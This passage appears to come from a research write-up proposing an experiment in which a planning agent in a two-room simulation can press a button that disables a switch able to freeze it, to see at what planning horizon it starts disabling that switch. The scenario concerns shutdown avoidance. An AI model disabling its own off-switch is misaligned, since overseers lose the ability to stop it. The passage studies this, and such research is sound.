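A direct test seems feasible with simulations researchers already use. They could add to the two-room task a switch that sometimes freezes the agent for the rest of the trial and a button that disables the switch, and include both in the world model's training data. Since the cost function is known, they could calculate the shortest planning window at which pressing the button should lower the cost, then lengthen the planner's window to see whether it starts pressing the button at that length.
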